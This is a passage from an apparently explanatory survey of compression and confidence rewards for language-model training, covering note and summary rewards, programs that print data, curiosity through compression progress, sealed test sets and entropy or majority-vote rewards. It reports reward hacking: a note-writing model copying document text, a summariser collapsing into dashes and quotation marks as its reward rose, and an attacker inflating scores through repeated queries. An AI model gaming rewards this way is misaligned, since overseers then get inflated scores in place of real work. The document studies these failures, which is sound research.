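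Sufficiency has no comparable protection, because the same model writes and reads the thought. Abbreviations or odd associations that mean nothing to a person could still work for that model. Yu and colleagues improved both properties by fine-tuning on a small set of good examples before RLVR, or by adding rewards for the two measures, which did not reduce accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* starts from the idea that sound reasoning should remain useful beyond the model that produced it, and rewards reasoning that still works when it is cut short and continued. A likelihood reward could use this idea by having a different model read the thought and predict the text. The thought would then have to be usable by a model that didn't write it, though it could still be wrong.

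## Rewarding summaries, notes and programs for the bits they save

A model can read a text and describe it, and a program can then measure how much the description shortens the text's encoding. The description may be a summary, notes for another model, or a computer program that prints the data exactly. This is the most literal way to use compression as a reward, and it only works if the reward subtracts the description's own length.

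### Paying for the message

The reward is

reward = L(data) − [L(message) + L(data | message)]

L(data) is the code length of the data without the message, L(message) is the number of bits needed to send the message, and L(data | message) is the code length of the data when the predicting model has the message in context. The bracketed term is the length of a two-part code. Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, write the same length as −log p(z) − log p(x | z), where z is the message and x is the data.

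Suppose a passage takes 500 bits to encode. If a 40-bit note cuts this to 400, its reward is 500 − (40 + 400) = 60. A full copy of the passage leaves almost nothing to encode but takes 500 bits to send, so its reward is about zero. If the reward didn't subtract the bits used to send the note or copy, the copy's reward would be about 500 and the note's only 100, so the model would learn to copy.

RLP doesn't need to count the bits used to send a thought, because a receiver can regenerate a thought written before the model saw the next token. Notes on a text depend on the text, which the receiver doesn't have yet, so they have to be sent. But because they are written after seeing the text, they can explain what actually happened. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, give the example of a baby who sees a cat, looks away, and later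 finds it asleep on the sofa. Few of the paths the baby might have predicted for the cat end on the sofa, but all the paths it imagines afterwards do, and these contain information about how high a cat can jump.

If one perfectly consistent set of probabilities supplied all the code lengths, sending the message and then the data would take exactly as many bits as sending the data and then the message. The reward would therefore equal −L(message | data), which is never positive. A note can save more bits than it takes to send only because real models fail to capture some patterns. For example, if the first letters of a poem's lines spell a name, a model predicting from left to right may miss the pattern, and a short note about it could produce a net saving.

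By contrast, an unpredictable fact such as the date of a meeting takes about as many bits to state in the notes as it saves in the text. Including it therefore adds roughly nothing to the reward, although it may be exactly what a reader needs. Systems that write useful notes therefore relax the penalty for length, usually by limiting the number of tokens or subtracting a small amount for each one. A per-token penalty also encourages odd shorthand, which a penalty in bits would discourage because unusual sequences take more bits to encode. Ten tokens of ordinary English might take 30 bits, while ten tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 take 166.

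### Notes for another model

Applied Compute's *Neural Cheat Sheets* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights that learned to write notes on short stories, research papers and patient records. A length penalty keeps the notes up to 20 times shorter than the original document. A frozen model then reads the notes, and the company tried two kinds of reward based on what that model does.

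The first reward, based on code length, is the average rise in the log-probability of the document's tokens when the reader has the notes, compared with when it has a reference summary or no notes. It needs no questions or labels, and it led the model to keep facts that make the document easier to reproduce. But the model also learned to copy text, and one version consistently wrote out the first 256 tokens of a fictional patient's record. The full formula would have given no reward for this, because encoding those tokens takes as many bits as it saves. A penalty on length alone treats copied words the same as any others.

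Applied Compute responded by limiting how much any one token can contribute. Copying a patient's name might raise its probability from 1/1,024 to nearly 1, which saves 10 bits, as much as saving 1 bit on each of ten other tokens. The new reward passes each token's gain through a curve that flattens out, so ten small gains count for more than one large one. The copying stopped, but the reward is no longer a code length, and it also gives less credit for any rare detail that matters in one place, such as the dose of a drug.

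The second reward measures how well the reader answers multiple-choice questions about the document from the notes alone. Applied Compute first rewarded the probability of the right answer, but the model added vivid detail that raised that probability on questions the reader already got right, and accuracy on new documents did not change. Applied Compute then rewarded accuracy itself, plus a small term for how far the right answer's log-probability exceeds that of the most likely wrong answer. The notes became dense and sometimes barely grammatical, with entries such as "Labs: normal eGFR, low vitamin D, supplement."

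With these notes, the reader came most of the way to the accuracy it reaches when it keeps its full internal record of the document. The notes take up several orders of magnitude less space than that record. A model trained on other kinds of document did about as well on short stories as one trained on short stories. This reward is less unsupervised than the first because it needs an answer key, and where a collection had no questions, the company generated them with other AI models.

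### Rebuilding a missing history

AI agents that search the web or write software produce long records of their actions, and rereading the whole record at every step takes a lot of compute. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a summariser with 2 billion weights to shorten these records. The method cuts the old part of a record into blocks of about 512 tokens, hides half of them, and has a frozen model reconstruct the hidden blocks with the help of the summary. An AI judge estimates how much of the original the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction the original supports. The reward is the sum of these two scores minus a penalty for the summary's length.

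This reward measures neither code length nor task success. The judge compares meanings, so the exact wording of the original hardly matters, and nobody runs the agent's task during training. The task appears only in the tests, in which the same agent worked with different kinds of memory:

| Memory | Web search, score | Cost per question | Software, share solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
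| Full history | 0.52 | $0.170 | 0.63 | $0.286 |
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | $0.044 | 0.56 | $0.082 |
| Summariser before training | 0.29 | $0.031 | 0.51 | $0.073 |
| SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 | 0.59 | $0.071 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same small model. Training on reconstruction raised the search score by 0.19 at a similar cost, so information that helps to rebuild a record evidently also helps to continue the work. The benefit was much smaller on questions about long conversations, where SumOne scored 0.47, the untrained summariser 0.43 and the full history 0.77. A summary has to include the details someone will later ask about, and the reconstruction reward contains no information about which details those are.

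### Programs that print the data

When the message is a program, L(data | message) is zero if the program prints the data exactly and infinite otherwise. The shortest two-part code is therefore the shortest program that prints the data. Yoran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a benchmark on this idea, in which a model receives a sequence of bytes and writes a program to reproduce it.

One of their examples is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, made of arbitrary numbers followed by regular runs such as 110, 113, 116. Gzip can't shorten it because too few strings repeat. Encoding it with a language model takes 416 bits, and the model needs extra bits each time one run ends and another begins because it predicts the change poorly. A program in a small language designed for such sequences takes 320 bits, 181 of which are used to list the arbitrary numbers. The program therefore saves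 96 bits compared with the language model, not counting the size of the model or of the software that runs the program.

Yoran and colleagues tested language models on writing programs that output 128-byte sequences. The sequences came from recorded speech, human DNA and Wikipedia, or were artificial with built-in patterns. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 54% of the Wikipedia sequences, but those programs were on average almost twice as long as the gzipped text. In a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, more than 95% of those for real data just repeated the input in some form, compared with 20% of those for artificial sequences.

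Those models date from 2024, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current models could do. The copying is more informative. A 128-byte passage may have no pattern regular enough to make a program shorter than the passage itself, in which case copying is close to the right answer. The benchmark accordingly gives a model that copies no advantage over storing the original. The measure is hard to cheat because a program either reproduces the data or doesn't, and every character of the program counts toward its size.

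The researchers also trained a model with 8 billion weights, using supervised learning on a million artificial sequences and the programs that had generated them. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs 44% shorter than gzip's output, but almost none of the real ones. Yoran and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, with a reward for correct programs and a preference for short ones. This would let a model practise on real data, for which nobody knows the best program. But a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all copy the input equally well, and most groups on real data might be like that at first.

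### Charging agents for unusual behaviour

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, compress an agent's actions instead of text. Their method, ReuseRL, is based on the idea that an agent will cope better with new tasks if its successful behaviour consists of a few reusable routines. A simple rule assigns each action to one of a small set of skills, such as exploring or taking an object. The method then builds a dictionary of phrases, which are short sequences of skills that recur in successful runs. It adds a phrase only if this shortens the combined encoding of the dictionary and the runs.

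A game of household tasks has five skills, so specifying one takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Suppose the agent succeeds in many runs by exploring, taking an object, transforming it and delivering it. Listing those four skills separately takes 9.3 bits per run. Storing them in the dictionary as one phrase takes 11.3 bits, including 2 for its length. The dictionary then has six entries, so naming any one takes 2.6 bits. This saves 6.7 bits on each such run, and after two runs the total saved exceeds the 11.3 bits needed to store the phrase.

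The agent earns a reward of 1 for a successful run, minus a penalty proportional to the number of phrases, rather than bits, needed to describe the run. Failed runs incur no such penalty. The game itself determines whether the agent succeeded. Because the agent controls the behaviour that the method encodes, it could make that behaviour easy to encode by doing very little if there were no separate test of success.

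Xu and colleagues compared ReuseRL with ordinary GRPO and with a plain charge for each step. These are the percentages of tasks solved by models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion weights:

| Task | Success reward only | Charge per step | Charge per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, familiar kind | 84.3 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar kind | 79.9 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Cooking game | 75.0 | 64.0 | 81.7 |
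| Arithmetic puzzle | 68.5 | 77.0 | 80.4 |

On the household tasks, nearly all of the gain comes from brevity. Using the dictionary instead of the plain length penalty led to one more completed task out of 140 and two more out of 134. The cooking game gives stronger evidence for the dictionary. Some ingredients in the game are already cooked, and cooking them again burns them. Burned food accounted for 74% of failures under the plain length penalty, compared with 21% under ordinary GRPO and 3% under ReuseRL.

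The result also depends on human choices. Xu and colleagues wrote the list of skills for each game by hand. On the arithmetic puzzle, ReuseRL's advantage over ordinary GRPO almost disappeared when they built the dictionary only from the current batch, leaving out earlier successes. In the cooking game, leaving them out worked slightly better.

### When the score prefers the wrong summary

A reward of this kind is useful only if it ranks good descriptions above bad ones. stin.cm's *Poirot's Judgement*, a small test by one person, checks this on 25 texts, such as meeting notes and web articles. The title refers to Agatha Christie's detective, whose perfect notes on a case would leave no surprises for a reader of the novel. Each text has one good summary and two worse ones that are too short, too long, incomplete or partly invented. Pairing the good summary with each worse one gives 50 pairs,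 of which guessing would rank 25 correctly on average.

| Score | Scoring model | Pairs ranked as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the text given the summary, with a mild length penalty | GPT-2 | 30 |
| Bits saved per token of summary | GPT-2 | 20 |
| Share of the text's bits saved, with a length limit | GPT-2 | 35 |
| Description length | GPT-2 | 23 |
| Share of the text's bits saved, with a length limit | Gemma | 47 |

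Description length, the score closest to the formula that counts the summary's own bits, did slightly worse than guessing because it favoured tiny, useless summaries. GPT-2 learned mostly from web prose and handles bullet points and headings badly, so a well-organised summary probably helped it little. If no summary saves as many bits as it takes up, the shortest one scores best, and an empty one would score better still. That is correct for transmitting the text, but people want summaries to save reading time, which the formula doesn't measure.

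Replacing GPT-2 with Google's Gemma as the scoring model, with the formula unchanged, raised the number of correctly ranked pairs from 35 to 47 out of 50. The higher figure probably overstates how well the score works, since the same person wrote the examples, decided which summaries were good, and tried one score after another on the same pairs.

A second test used 48 records of coding agents, each with a faithful summary and deliberately faulty ones. The share of bits saved was no better than chance at detecting invented facts, scoring the faithful summary higher in 24 of the 48 cases. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) explain in *MaxIM* that adding a false sentence to a true summary need not make the original harder to predict. The reverse score, the probability of the summary given the original, detected the invented facts in 45 of the 48 cases, because a model given the original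 assigns a low probability to unsupported claims.

The reverse score worked badly as a reward. In stin.cm's *Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, the same person used it to train a small Qwen model. Within 30 steps the model was repeating a class name from the code, and later it wrote only dashes and quotation marks. Like any model scored on its own text, it could raise its score by choosing tokens that are likely in any context. Subtracting the probability the summary would have without the original from the score prevented the gibberish. Even so, the average faithfulness rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 2.1 to 3.0 and then fell to 1.5 while the reward kept rising.

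Rewarding summaries for making the original text easier to predict gave erratic results. The best summary, rated 4, received a lower reward than three summaries rated 2, so in this single run the reward did little more than penalise gibberish. stin.cm considers the signal honest but hard to optimise, which seems too generous given these results. Its view that there is no easy way to exploit the signal also seems too generous, because Applied Compute's model exploited a very similar reward by copying the start of the document.

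A message also need not be true to help reconstruct something. Anthropic (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal state in words and a second to rebuild that state from the description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that this objective does not require the descriptions to be accurate or even legible, and that Anthropic found most of their claims implausible.

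Jeong and colleagues, at Google, had more success by combining three rewards. Their model reads a scientific paper in pieces and keeps a summary of at most 500 tokens. The first reward is how much the summary raises the log-probability of the answers to questions about the paper. The second is how much the model's latest reading and previous summary raise the log-probability of the new summary. This is the same kind of difference that drifted in stin.cm's experiment. The third is whether a frozen reader answers the questions correctly. The first and third rewards measure success at a task, and none of the three is the code length of the paper.

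On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, training with the third reward alone gave a score of 54.4. Adding the first reward lowered the score to 51.5, though this difference could be chance. The first two rewards without the third gave 50.3, and all three together gave 66.4. The second reward did not reduce false claims in summaries of papers, where they were already rare, at about 1% or less. In a separate test on conversations, where the model has to infer what a user wants, the second reward reduced false claims from 6.5% to 4.3%.

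The score also depended on how long the log-probability rewards lasted. The score of 66.4 came from a run that phased out both of them halfway through training, leaving only the reward for the reader's success. When Jeong and colleagues kept them to the end, the score was 57.1.

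## Compression progress as a reward for curiosity

Compression progress is the reduction in code length that comes from improving the predictor. It differs from the reduction that comes when a thought or a summary makes one passage easier to predict but leaves the predictor unchanged. Rewarding compression progress favours data from which the learner can still learn, so the reward can guide the choice of what to read, watch or try next. Researchers call this artificial curiosity.

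### Rewarding the improvement

The idea comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on it since 1990. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, describes an agent that stores everything it has done and observed, and keeps looking for a shorter encoding of that history. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs for the history h, including the bits that describe p. When learning replaces the old compressor with a new one, the reward is

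r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

If the old compressor needs 1,000 bits to encode the same data that the new one encodes in 900, the reward is 100. If the next round of learning leaves the code length at 900, the reward is zero. A reward for low code length would be the same after both rounds.

The compressors from before and after learning have to encode the same history. Otherwise the agent could switch from a newspaper to a page of repeated letters, and the fall in code length would look like learning.

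In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) lists four components of a curious agent: a model that predicts or compresses the agent's history, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a controller that learns by reinforcement which actions lead to more of this reward. Pretraining a language model involves the first two, but developers choose the data, whereas in Schmidhuber's design the controller's actions determine what data the model receives next.

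The agent can add this reward to an ordinary one for completing tasks. Schmidhuber assumes in his formal treatment that compressing the history is worthwhile, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

### Darkness, noise and patterns

Suppose an agent watches a lamp and records 1,000 times whether it is on or off. These are rough code lengths for three kinds of lamp:

| What the lamp does | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
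|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off, as the agent already expects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flashes at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follows a pattern the agent has yet to learn | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

Suppose an agent can watch three lamps. One stays dark, one flickers at random, and one follows a pattern the agent can learn. An agent rewarded for encoding what it sees in a short code would watch the dark lamp forever. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would stay with the random lamp, because its errors there never decrease. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching a screen full of static. Only a reward for compression progress favours the third lamp, and that reward stops once the agent has learned the pattern.

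Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, used prediction error as its reward. He later explained that this design was based on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large. His 1991 version instead rewarded the predictor's expected improvement.

Schmidhuber argues that a controller can learn to pursue a reward that disappears once earned. In his example, each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes contain noise. No red box is worth opening twice, but the controller can still learn to open the next unopened red box.

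Whether something counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random, and a model that uses only the statistics of recent digits will never predict the next one better than chance, so it gets no reward from them. A learner that could search for programs might find the short program that computes π and get a large reward.

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) applies the same reasoning to music, science and jokes. A song heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, while one with an unfamiliar rhythm and tonality may seem too irregular. The best choice is a song with a regularity the listener doesn't know yet but can pick up quickly. This account of human curiosity is appealing, but Schmidhuber supports it mainly with examples and proposes psychological experiments that would test it.

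The claim about noise has better evidence. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) trained a second network to estimate how large the predictor's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. The two are equal on average for pure noise, so the reward averages zero.

They tested this on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent visited. In a noisy version, one extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Rewarding progress made exploration more robust to noise, but not better in general. With the progress reward, coverage fell from 76.5% without noise to 67.0% with it, while with one form of prediction-error reward it fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. But without noise, the agent explored more with four of the six other rewards than with the progress reward. The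 best of those four still reached 61.0% with noise, and with only five runs of each, the difference from the progress reward's 67.0% could be chance.

### Progress on a hidden test

Schmidhuber's reward measures how much better the agent gets at compressing its own history, which grows as the agent acts. Rewards earned at different times are based on different data, so their total does not measure improvement on any fixed task. An agent might earn rewards by creating puzzles for itself to solve.

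Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measure progress on a fixed test instead. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people or programs optimise for it. The test is "sealed", meaning that the agent can't choose, change or inspect its contents. If E(θ) is the average loss on the test of a model with weights θ, the reward at step t is

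r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

and the total over T steps is

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = E(θ_0) − E(θ_T)

Each loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the loss goes 3, 2, 3, 2, the rewards are +1, −1 and +1, and their total of 1 equals the improvement from 3 to 2. If the agent were rewarded for decreases in the loss but not penalized for increases, it would receive 2. It could then forget and relearn the same material indefinitely, receiving 1 more each time.

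The formula also shows that an agent maximising its total reward over a whole run is minimising its final loss. On a fixed test, rewarding progress and rewarding a low code length therefore favour the same end result and differ only in when the agent receives the reward. The dark lamp is not a problem here because the agent cannot choose the data on which it is scored.

Noise in the test data can contribute a little reward at first. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 on a fair coin, its loss is 0.74 bits per toss above the minimum, so the reward for learning that the coin is fair cannot exceed 0.74 bits per toss. Mittal and Gupta prove the general result, in which the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, and check the core of their theory in the proof language Lean.

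### How large the test must be

A real test has a limited number of items, so a model's score on it can differ from its true loss. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. The total reward depends only on the first and last measured losses, and each can be wrong by at most Δ. The reward can therefore exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the training takes.

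If the agent can reach only N different models, fixed before anyone draws the test items, and every loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test items. Take 1,000 possible models, 512 items, a maximum loss of 4.6 and a 5% chance of failure. Δ is then at most 0.47, so the reward could overstate the improvement by up to 0.94. Halving that error would take four times as many items.

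The formula is of little use for a language model. The smallest Qwen3 model has weights that fill 4.8 billion bits, so they have 2 to the power of 4.8 billion possible settings. If all of these are counted, the formula requires about 3.5 trillion test items to bring Δ down to 0.1. Training can reach only a tiny fraction of the settings, so the number of items actually needed is presumably much smaller, but this count does not show how much smaller. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee becomes meaningless for a model that could memorise the test.

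### Breaking the assumptions

Mittal and Gupta also broke the theorem's assumptions on purpose, mostly using small models and puzzles made of coloured grids. The losses use natural logarithms:

| Change to the reward | Total reward | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for gains, ignores losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Measures progress on the agent's own data | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Lets the agent train on a 24-item test | 2.39 | −1.50 |

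The second row matters most for Schmidhuber's original proposal because it shows that an agent can make rapid progress on data it has selected while learning little of what the test covers. This is a fault only if the test covers what the agent is supposed to learn, and an agent meant to explore should make progress on things nobody thought to test.

An agent that sees its scores can inflate its apparent progress even if the test items are secret. In another experiment, an attacker made 8,000 queries against a 200-item test and saw only the score each time. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24. The formula's limit of 1.64 applies to 8,000 models fixed in advance, but the attacker used earlier scores to choose later models. Rounding the scores prevented the attack, as did releasing a score only once. A single score would give a reinforcement learner little to learn from,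 though, so rounding or a larger test seems more practical.

The progress reward was only modestly useful for choosing training data. Mittal and Gupta had a scheduler choose among 24 sources of learnable puzzles and eight sources of noise. The scheduler chose noise for 50% of training when rewarded for prediction error and 22% when rewarded for progress, compared with 25% for random choice. Final accuracy was 38.7% with the progress reward, 37.6% with random choice and 33.8% with the prediction-error reward. Training only on the learnable sources gave 39.1%, so there was little room to improve on random choice.

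The theorem guarantees that the reward does not greatly overstate improvement on the test, but not that the agent will improve or that the test includes everything people care about. Mittal and Gupta state that the theorem is not a safety guarantee. Someone also has to choose the test, so the reward still depends on a human decision about what is worth learning, which it was supposed to avoid.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

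An agent can measure its compression progress only after it has used the computing power to learn. In their ICML position paper *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore define the interestingness of data as the compression progress an agent can expect from further work on it.

They imagine plotting the shortest description found so far against the effort spent looking for it. The curve is flat for long stretches and drops whenever the search finds a new regularity. In their theory, the chance of another drop depends mostly on how long ago the last one occurred, and little on the size or number of earlier drops. They measure this "stagnation length" by how many bits of model complexity the search has added since the last drop. For a stagnation length of s, the probability of another drop is roughly 2^(−s), apart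 from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each extra bit without progress therefore halves the chance, and ten bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

These results depend on what kind of data the world is likely to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare two assumptions, that data are strings typed at random or that they are the outputs of programs typed at random. The halving rule holds for both, but random programs produce more hidden structure. If the best description so far is 20 bits longer than the model complexity already searched, the expected progress is about 95 times greater for the outputs of random programs than for random strings. Under a third assumption, which makes outputs that take a long time to compute very unlikely, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

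The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck, for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress. However, the texts in a library and the data in a laboratory are not the outputs of random programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that in structured fields, such as biology or climate science, a long history of discoveries may be a better guide than the most recent one.

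Herrmann and Schmidhuber also describe how their curves might apply to training neural networks, to chains of thought and to larger models. These are analogies so far. Their conference slides, *Position*, list the same three applications without results.

### Trials with language models

Some experiments with language models use learning progress to choose what the model practises. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 248 million weights to play a text game in which it picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water. Impossible goals act like noise because practice never improves the results.

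A second copy of the model learned to estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal. The agent mostly chose goals in proportion to how much this estimate had recently changed. Because the estimator treated similar goals alike, the agent didn't have to try each one many times. Among the methods that didn't use human-made groups of goals, only this one had reached 90% success on every type of possible goal after 500,000 attempts. A method that used such groups learned faster, partly because people had put all the impossible goals into one group.

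Progress in this experiment is a change in success rate, not in code length, and it is used only to select goals. The agent is trained with a reward for success in the game. Gaven and colleagues count a decline as much as an improvement, so that the agent returns to goals it has begun to forget. That is sensible for choosing what to practise, but as a reward it would add up to 3 for the sequence 3, 2, 3, 2, one for each change, and encourage forgetting even more than a reward that counts only improvements.

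Larger models have learned from rewards for another model's progress. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models with 4 to 27 billion weights and rewards them for how much a simulated student learns about mathematics. The student is a language model with frozen weights, so it can learn only from the conversation in its context. On a set of mathematics dialogues, the largest tutor scored higher for teaching quality than any other tested. The study also found that the measure of learning determines whether the reward favours teaching or just telling the student the answer.

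Other systems use a proxy for progress that takes less compute. *OpenSIR* (2025) has a model write mathematics problems for itself, and gives higher scores to problems that it solves at an intermediate rate and that differ from earlier ones. An intermediate solve rate suggests that the model has something left to learn, but doesn't prove it, since a model would guess coin tosses correctly half the time and never improve. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines progress directly, as the change in performance on a task after a number of further decisions about what to train on. Nobody can observe that change when making the first decision, which is the difficulty Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe.

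None of these projects rewards a language model for the bits that its own learning saves. The one that measures the model's own progress used a small model in a single game, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from it to open-ended learning in the real world. The amount of computation required is one likely obstacle. RLP can score 16 thoughts by running the same model 16 times, but scoring 16 documents by compression progress would require training a separate copy of the model on each document and then testing every copy. The effect of one document on a large model would also probably be too small to measure reliably.

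## Rewards from a model's own confidence and agreement

A confidence reward depends only on the model's own probabilities or on agreement among its attempts, so He and colleagues call it "intrinsic" and corpus-based rewards "external". It takes little extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities as it generates text, and GRPO already samples several attempts per prompt.

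Confidence and agreement are used as rewards because language models tend to be less confident about problems they cannot solve, and because an answer that many attempts agree on is more likely to be right. Training on confidence assumes that the correlation between confidence and correctness will still hold once the model is rewarded for being confident.

### Three measures of confidence

At each position t of an output with T tokens, the model has a probability distribution pₜ over its vocabulary V. The entropy of that distribution, H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), is zero if the model is certain of the next token and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, which rewards low average entropy:

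r(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ)

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor. Its reward, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution U to the model's distribution:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T|V|)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(|V| pₜ(v))

Both rewards favour peaked distributions, but they can disagree about which distribution is more confident. These are their values, in bits, for a vocabulary of four tokens:

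| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.83 |
| 0.498, 0.498, 0.002, 0.002 | 1.04 | 2.99 |

RENT gives its highest reward when one token has a probability of 91%, while Intuitor gives its highest reward when two tokens are about equally likely and the others have almost no probability. Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so in a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it depends mostly on tokens the model would almost never write.

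Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, measures agreement instead. The model attempts a question many times, and a program extracts the final answers:

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most frequent one, and 0 otherwise

If five of eight attempts give the answer 12, those five get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. This method requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, whereas RENT and Intuitor can score any text.

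A method closely related to RENT rewards the average log-probability of the output's tokens. This is the negative of the output's code length per token, so it is a compression reward applied to text the model wrote itself.

### The claims of 2025

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition maths problems, with seven attempts at each. They compared self-certainty with rewards based on the true answers and on the most frequent answer. The scores are percentages, and the last two columns are programming tests:

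| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor, which uses a model's own confidence as the reward, scored two to three points below training on true answers in mathematics, although "Learning to Reason without External Rewards" concludes that it matches it. Intuitor did better in programming, which is striking because none of the training problems involved code. With a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. That model had been writing repetitive text before training, and it can't have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had most of the ability.

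TTRL produced the largest gains. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, took a majority vote, and trained on 32 of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The training used the test questions themselves, but not their correct answers. The trained model was also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which is possible because the vote improves as the model does. Gains elsewhere were smaller but still substantial. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

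Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained on the unlabelled test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K. They included two useful controls, a reward for putting the answer in the right format and a reward of 0 or 1 chosen at random. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 |
| Correct format only | 52.8 |
| Random | 52.8 |
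| Intuitor | 55.5 |
| TTRL | 55.9 |
| RENT | 57.7 |

A random reward therefore achieved about a third of RENT's improvement. Nearly half of RENT's lead over the random reward comes from the 30 AIME problems. On GSM8K, where training and test questions were separate, RENT raised this model's accuracy by only half a point, slightly less than the format reward did. But it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same test by 11 points, compared with one point for the format reward. Rewarding confidence seems to add some improvement beyond what random and format rewards achieve, but much less than the gains over an untrained model suggest.

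### The sharpening argument

He et al. explain how these rewards can help at first but do harm later. They argue that confidence rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, making its likely outputs more likely without adding outside information.

The argument is simplest for majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model reaches its most frequent answer. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales. Here r is 1 for outputs that reach the majority answer and 0 for all others, so the new probability is

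p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a share of 40% grows to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The formula does not depend on the correct answer, so the majority's share grows by the same amount whether the majority is right or wrong.

Repeating the formula assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy. If the KL penalty is always measured against the same frozen model, the optimum stays at 64%. In practice, a frozen model may offer little protection, because developers often use a very small β. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005, which, with a reward of 0 or 1, would multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰ in a single round of exact optimization.

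From this, He and colleagues derive a theorem that p converges geometrically to 1, with the remaining gap eventually shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. As stated in their main text, the theorem assumes only that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. These assumptions are too weak to guarantee convergence to 1, because a share that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises forever without passing 50%.

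The proof in their appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the exact solution. Under that assumption, p does converge to 1. One inequality in the proof is reversed, but the conclusion still holds because p never falls below its starting value. The rate of convergence depends on η, however. If every update covers exactly that fraction, the gap between p and 1 is eventually multiplied by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) at each step. With β = 1, this factor is 0.37 for exact updates but 0.94 if each update covers a tenth of the distance.

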